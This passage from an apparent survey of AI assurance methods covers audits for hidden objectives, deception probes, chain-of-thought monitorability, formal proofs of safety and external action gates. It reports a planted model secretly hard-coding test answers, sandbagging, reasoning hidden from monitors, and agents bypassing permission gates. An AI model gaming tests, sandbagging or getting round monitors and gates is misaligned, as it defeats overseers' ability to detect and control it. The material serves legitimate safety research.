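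Part of the problem was that the agent failed to use good evidence. One model secretly hard-coded answers to test cases, and an internal tool detected the input and output formats of programming problems. The agent still asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. A more capable auditor might do better with the same tools, but Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own.

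Seth and Sankarapu cite *AuditBench* as a sign that narrow internal evidence is already practical, but its results support that view only in part. As a rough estimate from those results, if an audit finds a hidden aim 58% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability that a model has one from an assumed 10% to about 4.5%. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, so a clean result would lower that probability only to about 8%.

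Both estimates assume that auditors never flag a model that has no planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues could not test this, because every model in the set had one. In the sandbagging game, the auditors' most common error was flagging models that were not sandbagging.

### Probes for deception

The pilot's 0.95 threshold draws on earlier experiments by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Seth and Sankarapu report that linear probes in those experiments separated honest from strategically deceptive answers with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

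When deception is rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate means that most alarms are false. Suppose an agent takes a million actions and 100 of them are deceptive. A probe with these error rates would flag at least 95 of the 100, along with about 10,000 honest actions, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Someone would have to investigate the alarms, but that is far less work than reviewing a million actions.

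Research from 2026 is mixed on how well probes carry over to new situations. *Telling FIBS* reports that they effectively detect sabotage and catch deception that a model does not put into words. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe notable failures even in simple cases, including false alarms on honest answers. A single general-purpose probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108. Organisations would therefore do better to decide which kinds of deception worry them and build a probe for each, but an auditor looking for an unknown aim can't easily do that.

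Probes can do worse than chance outside the subject they were trained on. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an average of 0.376 across four models in such tests, where chance would be 0.5. It also shows one way that such a result can mislead. If a model answers truthfully in every training example, a probe cannot learn to distinguish what is true from what the model is about to say. If the probe learned to detect what the model is about to say, its true and false labels will be reversed when the model lies.

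In these experiments, probes trained only on truthful contexts scored near zero at the final layer. Probes trained on both truthful and deceptive contexts scored 1.000, so the model did contain the information. This result means that a failed probe is poor evidence that a model lacks the information, and that auditors need examples of the model lying before they can rely on a probe to detect it. The paper does not claim that the result explains the earlier failures.

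### Visible reasoning as a partial window

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This chain of thought is an output, so it counts as behavioural evidence, but it often includes steps that the final answer leaves out. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended monitoring it for signs of intent to misbehave, but warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor it might be fragile.

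In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that models had trouble controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, which makes it harder for them to hide things from a monitor. Two months later, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe ways oversight could degrade.

By December, AISI had test results that supported the same conclusion. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening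 faster than they expected.

One of these properties is a model's need to write its reasoning down. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives results from AISI's mathematics tests. Without written working, earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student up to about 6 minutes, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning would miss all of that work.

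OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that are better at predicting text after their initial training can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some changes in architecture also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning shows. Both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but together they suggest that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) gathers further evidence for the link between text prediction and unwritten reasoning, and asks all leading developers to publish their own figures.

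Training may be able to restore some lost monitorability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, took three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable and rewarded them for reasoning that is informative about their own output. Monitorability improved in all three. The method avoids training the model against a monitor, since that could teach the model to evade it. Still, reasoning that is a good guide to what a model will do can omit the model's reasons for doing it.

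The decline also matters to people who rely on testing and safety cases. OpenAI calls monitorability a "core pillar" of its safety cases and has so far relied partly on written reasoning to provide it. If that reasoning becomes less informative, developers will need either internal evidence or stronger controls on what their agents can do.

### Objections and what would settle them

Critics say internal methods are too immature for regulators to use. In several studies, sparse autoencoders, which are designed to split activations into features people can interpret, did worse than simple probes. Seth and Sankarapu agree that the methods are immature, so they propose a voluntary pilot rather than a legal requirement.

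A developer could also fake the evidence by training a model to give clean probe readings while other parts of it produce the dangerous behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu answer that three kinds of evidence are harder to fake than one. But the three may fail together, because the verifier reruns the developer's code on the developer's model, and one mistake in that code could affect every result. Butler and Finelli raised a similar problem when they rejected the assumption that separately written flight programs fail independently.

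The objection that Seth and Sankarapu take most seriously is that internal evidence could itself create false confidence. A verifier might reproduce a probe result exactly even though the probe measures the wrong thing, and the technical detail could make the claim look better supported than it is. Seth and Sankarapu have no full answer to this, but they say governments should ask developers to prove narrower claims if the pilot cannot produce reliable evidence.

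Supporters of control arguments doubt that anyone needs to know whether a model has hidden aims, since good safeguards limit the damage either way. Seth and Sankarapu reply that control limits the risk only while the safeguards work, and that laws often concern the model itself. A company therefore needs to prove that its model has no hidden aims if it makes that claim, but not if it claims only that its safeguards can contain the model.

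Seth and Sankarapu list three developments that would make them substantially revise their view if they happened within two to three years:

- Evaluators routinely catch hidden objectives before release without using internal evidence.
- Pilots show that internal evidence is no better than well-designed behavioural tests at telling aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones.
- Oversight bodies accept evidence about a developer's processes as sufficient proof that catastrophic risks are absent, including under the rules now marked red.

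Any one of these would suggest that the audit gap is temporary, and two would mean that their proposal is misdirected. The third is an odd test, because a regulator can accept unsound evidence. *AuditBench* already gives some support to the second, since outside tools beat internal ones, though it tested only one auditing agent on planted behaviours. It gives less support to the first, because even the best outside tool missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs.

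## The view that safety should be proved mathematically

Tests cover only the inputs that testers try, and probes detect only the patterns that researchers trained them to find. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that safety-critical AI systems need guarantees of this kind and that tests alone cannot supply them.

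The case for mathematical proof is strongest where someone is trying to make the system fail. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A model can also contain a backdoor, a behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off, and some backdoors are cryptographically hard to find without the trigger. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI safety with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better civil engineering theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports designing from a good theory more than it supports requiring proofs, since bridge engineers rarely prove theorems about a bridge.

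Proofs would also help outsiders. A regulator could read the specification and object to it, and a rival company or foreign government could check the proof without trusting whoever wrote it.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call their approach guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world
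- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

The verifier does not need to explain how the AI system works. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical and can be done with a few hundred lines of code. An untrusted agent could therefore write a proof of its own safety, and it would still count as verification as long as the agent did not control the checker or choose the specification.

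The guarantee holds only within the world model, which may be wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an agent that provably meets its specification in the model for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 1 in 10,000, the bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over 10,000.

Someone also has to justify the value of ε. By the 3/n rule, supporting an ε of 1 in 10,000 from observation alone would take about 30,000 independent steps in which the world model made no error. For claims about the outside world, a proof therefore moves much of the testing from the agent to the world model.

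### A payment limit and a ban on financial harm

Suppose an agent is allowed to pay suppliers up to £1,000 at a time. A small program, the permission checker, approves each proposed payment if the amount is a whole number of pounds from 1 to 1,000 and refuses it otherwise. The developer wants to prove that the checker never approves a payment above £1,000.

The proof has two cases. If the amount is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, the checker approves it, and the amount is within the limit. If the amount is anything else, including a negative number or a piece of text, the checker refuses it. These cases cover every possible input. The proof does not depend on the agent, so it holds even if the agent is malicious or rewrites itself every hour.

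The agent could still make ten payments of £900. To prevent this, the developer can add a daily limit of £5,000. The checker keeps a running total and approves a payment only if the new total would be at most £5,000. The total starts at zero, no approval can take it above £5,000, and a refusal leaves it unchanged, so by induction it never exceeds the limit.

That argument assumes the checker handles one request at a time. If it read a total of £4,500 for each of two £500 requests before updating the total for either, it would approve both and the agent would spend £5,500 in total.

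Now suppose the developer claims that the agent never causes financial harm. A £200 payment on a forged invoice is within both limits but still harms the company. Failing to pay an insurance premium also harms it if the office later burns down. The specification must define whether a sensible purchase that turns out badly counts as harm, over what period to measure harm, and what alternative to compare it with. The world model must cover fraud, prices and the company's future needs.

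| | No payment above £1,000 | No financial harm |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | One inequality | Definitions of harm and causation |
| World model | How the checker's code runs | Suppliers, fraud, markets and future events |
| Subject of the proof | A few lines of code | Every decision by the agent, including decisions not to act |
| How a valid proof could mislead | The agent has another way to pay | The model omits a type of loss |

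The payment limit also depends on the bank accepting payments only through the checker, the amounts being in pounds, and the computer running the code as the proof assumes. These assumptions are few and specific. An auditor can ask the bank which accounts and passwords can move the company's money, but nobody can list every way the company could lose it.

### Proofs written by AI systems

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that proving even simple properties of software took much specialist labour, which they hoped AI could automate. By 2026, AI systems were doing much of this work. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes how Claude Code, a general coding agent not specialised in theorem proving, wrote complete proofs for real software projects. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) reports that several established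 benchmarks of formal reasoning are close to saturation. Lean is a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every proof. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) lists a single researcher's AI-written Lean project of 986,391 lines.

A file that Lean accepts can still fail to prove the intended claim. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit that rejected 19 of 44 such proofs because they used a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. Software can detect the placeholder, but comparing a formal statement with its intended meaning takes judgement. When models translated problems into Lean for a 2025 benchmark, automated checks of meaning rejected most of the translations that Lean had accepted, and experts then found more errors. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining work is getting the specification right.

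In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a real counterpart to the payment checker. It examines every tool call an agent proposes and allows the call to run only if at least one permission covers it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and no error occurs while the checker evaluates the rules. A rule can also refer to earlier events, for example by requiring that the customer has confirmed this exact exchange. The checker takes its facts from the company's database and a log of events, so the agent cannot satisfy the rule just by claiming that the customer agreed.

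Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean that the checker's decisions always match the formal meaning of its rules. The checker stops forbidden actions only if it receives accurate facts and every consequential call passes through it. The proof also cannot show that the rules are right.

The team tested the checker on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with five Qwen models. Without the checker, the agents made at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids, and with it they made none. An AI judge also compared the agents' conduct with the full written policy, only part of which the team had translated into Lean. The judge flagged 9.7% of episodes without the checker and 5.6% with it. The judge makes mistakes, but some of the episodes flagged with the checker in place probably broke rules that the formal policy left out.

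Strict rules can also block useful work. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks that give agents malicious instructions, the checker cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. The success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, largely because agents in the experiment had permission to read data but not to change it.

Sankar and colleagues used an AI tool to draft their formal rules and then corrected them by hand. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a more automated method, in which a language model drafts rules from prompts and policy documents and a critic reviews them. On a medical benchmark, these rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded ones. A person still has to judge whether each formal rule has the same meaning as the original sentence.

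### The Gödel machine

The permission checker stays fixed while the agent changes. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed using proof to control those changes. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its environment, and the costs and rewards of its actions. A utility function, such as expected future reward, defines success. The searcher generates candidate rewrites of the machine's code and tries to prove that making a given rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace the searcher too.

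A machine that keeps its current code can still search for a better rewrite. A proof that a rewrite is better than keeping the code therefore also shows that rewriting now is better than waiting, and Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal. However, it is optimal only relative to the axioms and the utility function. If the utility function rewards profit and does not penalize fraud, the machine could prove that a fraudulent rewrite is useful. The machine must also ignore any improvement that it cannot prove with its axioms, time and memory.

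Some working systems require a more modest proof, that the new version of a program is equivalent to the old one. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) describes agents that search for a faster version of a program together with such a proof. If an agent replaced the payment checker this way, the £1,000 limit would still apply, because the new checker would give the same answers. Changes that add new abilities cannot meet this requirement, since they alter what the program does. Other designs, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, accept changes based on test results instead of proofs.

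### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

An agent that takes an action only if it can prove the action safe may want to build a successor with the same rule. The agent cannot check each of the successor's actions in advance, because the successor will face situations that the agent cannot foresee. The agent needs a general argument that the successor will act only on proofs, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore be safe.

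If the successor uses the same proof system, a theorem by the logician Martin Löb blocks the claim that whatever it proves is true. Let S be a consistent proof system that includes basic arithmetic, and write □P for "S proves P". Löb's theorem is:

If S proves □P → P, then S proves P.

To trust S in general, the agent would have to prove □P → P (if S proves P, then P is true) for every statement P. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for statements it can already prove. For example, if S proved □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, it would also prove the false statement 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent. In practice, the agent could approve only future actions it can already prove safe, which defeats the purpose of building a successor for new situations.

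Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, named this the Löbian obstacle. They call an agent "tiling" if it approves successors much like itself, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. An agent can prove that a weaker proof system is reliable, but if each successor uses a weaker system, each generation can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle but regarded the underlying problem as only partly solved.

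Limiting agents to short proofs does not automatically help, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for bounded proofs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how long the shortest proof of P might have to be, given a short proof of □P → P. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces full self-proof with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

Probabilistic reasoning offers another way around the obstacle, since Löb's theorem does not hold for it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility. The simplest result assumes that the environment rewards an agent only for what it does, not for how it thinks. Any policy that involves self-modification then has the same expected utility as one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to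 modify itself.

That agent chooses its entire policy in one calculation, which Demski and colleagues consider unrealistic. Their first result for an agent that decides one situation at a time assumes that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and go on to look for a better one. Even a complete result would show only that an agent keeps its properties, not that those properties are safe.

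The Löbian obstacle arises when an agent has to approve proofs that do not exist yet. If a fixed checker outside the agent examines each proof as it arrives, the agent does not need to trust its successor in advance. People still have to trust the checker, but it can be small and does not rewrite itself.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem establishes that no algorithm can examine an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has a given behavioural property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. A behavioural property concerns what a program does, not how its code is written.

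An algorithm that could tell whether any given program is safe would solve a problem that Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936, deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Suppose such an algorithm exists and that a program that runs forever without an answer counts as unsafe. For any program M and input w, we can write a new program that first runs M on w and then, if M stops, behaves like a known safe program. The new program is safe exactly when M stops on w, so the algorithm would decide whether M stops. If running forever counts as safe, the same argument works with a known unsafe program instead.

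No tool can therefore take any agent's code and always determine whether the agent will cause financial harm, or even whether it will ever request more than £1,000. But the theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, the two-case proof about the payment checker establishes a behavioural property for every input. Developers can also restrict a program to a finite number of states, which a verifier can in principle check one by one, though this may take far too long.

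Another option is for the verifier to accept only programs that come with a valid proof. This verifier is sound, meaning that it never accepts an unsafe program, but incomplete, because it rejects safe programs that lack a proof. By Rice's theorem, no verifier can be both sound and complete for all programs and always finish. Soundness matters more for safety, but incompleteness means that some good agents or updates never run.

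Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to change gates in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. They construct an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Therefore, no gate can accept all real improvements and nothing else. Adding randomness does not help, even if the gate only has to be right two-thirds of the time on each update.

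The guarantees hold again if the gate is limited to a finite list of updates and scores each one over a fixed running time, but they then apply only to that score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the score but lowers true performance.

### A 2026 argument that certification is impossible

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have lasting, certifiable safety. Its argument begins by applying Rice's theorem to AI safety, and this step holds.

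Its Theorem 7 also holds. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether its safety status will stay the same after its next self-modification. This applies when the rule of self-modification depends only on a system's behaviour and makes at least one safe system unsafe, and when a system that never responds counts as unsafe both before and after the change. Keeping the same status is then a behavioural property, so this is another case of Rice's theorem.

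An example in Gumbau Mezquita's paper contradicts its next conclusion, that even for a system known to be safe now, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after its next change. In the example, "safe" means that a program eventually answers every input, and the modification removes every answer except the one to input 0. Every modified program is therefore unsafe, and an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The hard part is deciding whether the original program was safe, which the conclusion assumes is already known.

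Some forms of self-modification rule out a general method for certifying safety in advance, but others do not. For example, suppose a program is "safe" if it gives the right answer to input 0, and each modification makes it treat input 0 as it previously treated input 1. Knowing that today's program is safe then does not help anyone predict whether tomorrow's will be, and no algorithm can make that prediction correctly for every program.

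Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any adequate supervisor of a general AI system must be a general AI system that nobody can certify. This assumes that a system can be verified only by sampling its behaviour, which always leaves some inputs unexamined. That is a good objection to relying on tests alone, but a proof checker works from code and a proof, and it can establish a fact about infinitely many inputs in finite time.

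The paper concedes that Theorem 7 does not apply to a system that can make only a small, fixed set of changes, though this restriction reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement. A developer who says that an agent "changes itself only within fixed bounds" has already accepted that reduction. The agent behind the payment checker could keep changing its behaviour forever, and its payments would stay within the limit as long as it could not alter or bypass the checker.

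### Specifications and the physical world

A more serious objection is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough for a useful proof. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. They add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI system can carry out complicated harmful plans only if the world is predictable enough to model. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan, while the system needs only one that works. People may also be unable to inspect the AI system's own model of the world.

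People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest specifying a range of possible human actions and proving that the system is safe for all of them. For instance, a company could assume that any invoice from an unknown supplier may be forged. The proof would then not depend on detecting forgeries, but the agent might be able to pay only suppliers on a fixed list.

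Vague terms such as "harm" are another problem. A developer can replace harm with something measurable, such as the number of customer complaints, but an agent could lower that number by making it harder to complain. This is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Requiring a chatbot never to give advice that it "believes" is harmful would need a reliable way to read the model's beliefs, which raises the unsolved problems of internal evidence.

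Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should do. They expect AI systems to help by criticising draft specifications and finding cases where two drafts conflict. They also note that some useful specifications do not mention "harm", such as a requirement that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens or that an AI chip works only in a permitted location.

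Even a narrow proof can fail if the hardware does not behave as the proof assumes. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending proofs to processors and sensors and adding devices that reveal tampering. They also propose a monitor that checks for signs that the world model is wrong and, if it finds them, switches to a backup system, such as one that brings a self-driving car to a safe stop. Developers would still have to test the monitor on realistic failures.

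## The view that each consequential action should be checked from outside

A proof can establish that a payment checker never approves more than £1,000, but the checker cannot detect a forged invoice. The evidence may be in the company's purchasing system, which records what the company ordered. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen proposes requiring an agent to collect such evidence from the systems that hold it before a high-risk action can take effect.

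The idea comes from human institutions. Physicians, judges and financial officers make consequential decisions without anyone inspecting their thoughts, but they have to produce evidence when they act. In Salfeld-Nebgen's example, a prescription for a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a clearance for drug interactions and a valid registration with the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). A separate authority vouches for each requirement, and none of these authorities needs to know why the doctor chose the drug.

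This approach suits agents because the facts that make an action safe are often outside the model. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes a user's account. The command's text is harmless, and whether the deletion does harm depends on what the user authorised. A build system can show that a software build passed its tests, which no probe of a model's activations can do. Like the payment checker, such a check works the same way whether the agent is honest, mistaken or hiding an aim.

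The comparison with institutions is incomplete, however, because medical boards examine doctors before licensing them and can discipline them later, so a doctor's registration already reflects a judgement about the person. Salfeld-Nebgen does not specify whose registration the AI agent would rely on in the prescribing example.

### From proposal to effect

Under this scheme the agent has no authority to carry out high-risk actions itself. It acts as a courier, in four steps:

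1. The agent declares the action it wants to take. The gate, which Salfeld-Nebgen calls a governance hub, issues a random identifier for the request and lists the facts that need attestation.
2. The agent contacts the system responsible for each fact. That system checks the fact and returns a signed statement with the result, the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The agent submits the statements. The gate verifies the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, confirms that nothing is missing, and applies a fixed policy to the facts. It refuses unless the policy permits the action.
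4. After an approval, the gate either carries out the action or gives the agent a signed permission for that action alone. It also logs the decision.

Each system signs its statements with a private key that the agent does not hold, so the agent can deliver a statement but cannot forge or alter one. The identifier prevents reuse, so a clearance for one patient cannot support a prescription for another. Because the policy always gives the same answer for the same facts, an outsider can later rerun it on the signed statements.

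### A prescription for a controlled drug

Suppose a clinical agent decides that an adult who has just transferred from another clinic needs a controlled painkiller. Salfeld-Nebgen's sample policy sets these conditions:

| Condition | Source of the attestation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is at least 18 | Patient-record system | Whether the record is correct |
| The drug-interaction check is clear | Drug-interaction service | Whether the service had a full list of the patient's medicines |
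| A valid DEA registration covers this class of drug | DEA licence register | Whether the drug suits the patient |
| The release of the patient's earlier records went through | A signed receipt from the gate | Whether those records are complete |

Suppose the outside systems sign their statements at 12:00 and the statements expire at 12:05. The gate approves the prescription if the agent submits them at 12:04, but refuses it at 12:06, and the agent then has to collect new ones. The gate also refuses if the interaction clearance is missing, even if the drugs are safe together.

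If the DEA suspends the registration at 12:02, the gate still approves at 12:04, because the statement was true when the register signed it and has not expired. A shorter expiry time narrows this gap. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) adds a second check just before execution, which refuses an approved action if the relevant conditions have changed too much. Similarly, Alglave and Cousot (2026) note in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* that a software agent may keep relying on a successful check after an edit has invalidated it.

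### What an approval verifies

An approval verifies that the named systems attested to the stated conditions for this request within the time limit, and that the policy permits the action on those facts. The attested facts could still be false. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an attestation as a verifiable claim that others can use without trusting the issuer's word. The signed statements only partly fit that definition, since a signature proves who made a statement but the gate still accepts its content on trust.

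Each fact in the example also has only one source. If the interaction service wrongly clears 1 in 1,000 dangerous combinations, the patient-record system and the DEA register will catch none of them. Adding conditions covers more kinds of error but does not make any single check more reliable. A second interaction service could make the interaction check more reliable, unless both use the same faulty data.

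The conditions may be inadequate. The sample policy doesn't cover the diagnosis or the dose, so an agent could prescribe an opioid to a healthy adult and meet every condition. Salfeld-Nebgen leaves the choice of conditions to the organisation and accepts that the gate does not check the agent's aims.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out similar limits for their own gate in *From Intent to Execution Grant*. Its approval does not establish that the request matches what a person intended, that the evidence is true, that every action goes through the gate, or that the outcome is correct. The gate distinguishes missing, expired, conflicting and unknown evidence, but none of these counts as a pass. Likewise, in audits, Zhao and colleagues call a claim undecidable when the records needed to decide it are lacking.

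### Implementations and measurements

Salfeld-Nebgen released a proof of concept, the Zero-Trust Action Hub, in May 2026, but the paper reports no measurements. Evidence that gates work in practice comes from related systems.

The closest example is a prototype that He and Yu (2026) describe in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, which ties each approval to evidence about the current state of the systems involved. Three experts labelled the correct decisions for 500 proposed actions, including firewall changes and data exports, and He and Yu then ran the actions through the prototype five times. The rate of unsafe approvals was 0.4%. The median time was 1.84 milliseconds for simple policy checks and 185 milliseconds when several automated reviewers had to vote. The test ran on one workstation with simulated targets, and He and Yu acknowledge that signed but false evidence remains a risk.

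Where the check is placed also matters. Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, studied simulated bank agents that had to verify a customer's identity before changing an account. One design enforced this by tracking the stage of the conversation, which failed when the software misjudged the stage. When the team attached the same check to the tools that change accounts, they found no unauthorised changes in 467 cases, and task success did not fall.

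Two other systems had no recorded security failures, but it remains unclear how much legitimate work a gate prevents. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, observed no unauthorised effects in 400 coding episodes, 231 of which ended with the task safely completed. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, reports that attackers successfully manipulated a model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive one. The median decision took 53 milliseconds. Uchibeke works for a company that develops this kind of system.

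### Harm from individually permitted actions

A gate that judges one action at a time can approve every step of a harmful plan. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes this and points out that institutions have the same weakness. *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, reports that harm from sequences of individually plausible actions occurred at an average rate of 21.0%, ranging from 5.7% to 37.6% across models.

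*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool, the file and the recipient are all acceptable, but sending this file breaks the user's instruction.

One gate tracks which data went into each file. In 120 runs with malicious content, it reduced unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. With the gate, each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. But the gate needs a complete record of events. When some events went unrecorded and it blocked every uncertain case, completion of harmless runs fell to 76.7%.

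Asking a person to approve the action is less effective. In an 80-person study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt. The rate fell to 32.5% when they saw a full log of earlier events, and to 24.2% when the prompt stated the combined consequence of those events, but the drop from 32.5% to 24.2% could be due to chance.

Salfeld-Nebgen's receipts can prove to the gate that a required earlier action took place. Proving that a forbidden action did not take place is harder, because ordinary steps such as copying rows between files never reach the gate. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends observing all of an agent's actions, including those the system is not meant to block.

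Even a complete history of one run is sometimes not enough. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose it offers 10 o'clock when the user's other appointment is an ordinary meeting and 11 o'clock when it is a confidential interview. Its choice then leaks the secret, but an assistant that leaks nothing could also have offered 11 o'clock. A monitor that sees only one run and never raises a false alarm therefore cannot flag the leak, however capable it is.

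Pandey and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants to detect such leaks must accept false alarms, test the agent offline on many samples, or compare runs as they happen. The developer can also prevent the leaks by showing the assistant only which times are free. For simpler cumulative harms, a gate that remembers earlier actions is enough. In 22 of 60 runs in one experiment, an agent disclosed more in total than its user had agreed to. Checking each action against the task's purpose reduced this to 20 runs, and adding up the disclosures reduced it to zero.

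These replies shift work to the people who write the rules. *ToolGuardian* (2026) found that the computation needed to check combinations was negligible compared with the effort of specifying which ones to forbid.

### Actions that bypass the gate

The gate's record can be perfect even when the agent bypasses the gate. Complete mediation, a principle from a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, requires every access to a protected object to pass through the authorisation that governs it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies this principle to agents and notes that mediation is complete only if the agent has no way to act except through the gate.

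The standard reply is to remove the agent's other means of acting. In He and Yu's design, the agent holds no lasting credentials for the systems it changes, and those systems accept changes only from the gate or through separately controlled emergency access. As with the payment checker, an auditor must also examine the target systems, for instance by checking which accounts the pharmacy accepts prescriptions from.

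Developers can be wrong about how much of an agent's activity their controls cover. *Governed MCP*, which describes a system that controls agents' tool calls, originally claimed that all 123 paths from agent to system went through its gate. A later version (2026) withdraws that claim after a new count found 59 paths, 43 of them controlled by the gate. A claim of complete coverage therefore needs a list of paths and a test of each one. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) limits its guarantee to actions that pass through the points where its developers installed controls.

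An action can also bypass the gate because nobody classified it as high-risk. Salfeld-Nebgen treats that classification as the organisation's job. Refusing every unlisted action would close the gap, but the agent could then do only what its operator had foreseen.

### Facts that no authoritative system holds

A checker can confirm a licence in a register but can't look up what a user wanted. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) separates conditions that software can test, such as whether a permission has expired, from those that need judgement, such as whether an action still serves the user's goal.

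Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* that nobody should call a user's intent "verified". They want systems to report whether an action passes or fails the rules and, separately, to estimate how likely it is to match the user's intent, stating the uncertainty. That estimate is hard to calibrate because later feedback shows what users tolerate rather than what they meant.

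Users can record some of their intent in advance. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested three coding agents on 128 tasks each. With the original requests, 13, 54 and 24 tasks respectively ended with changes outside the authorised scope. When the researchers added a statement of scope to each request, none did. This result shows that the agents followed clear limits, but it doesn't show that a gate would have caught violations.

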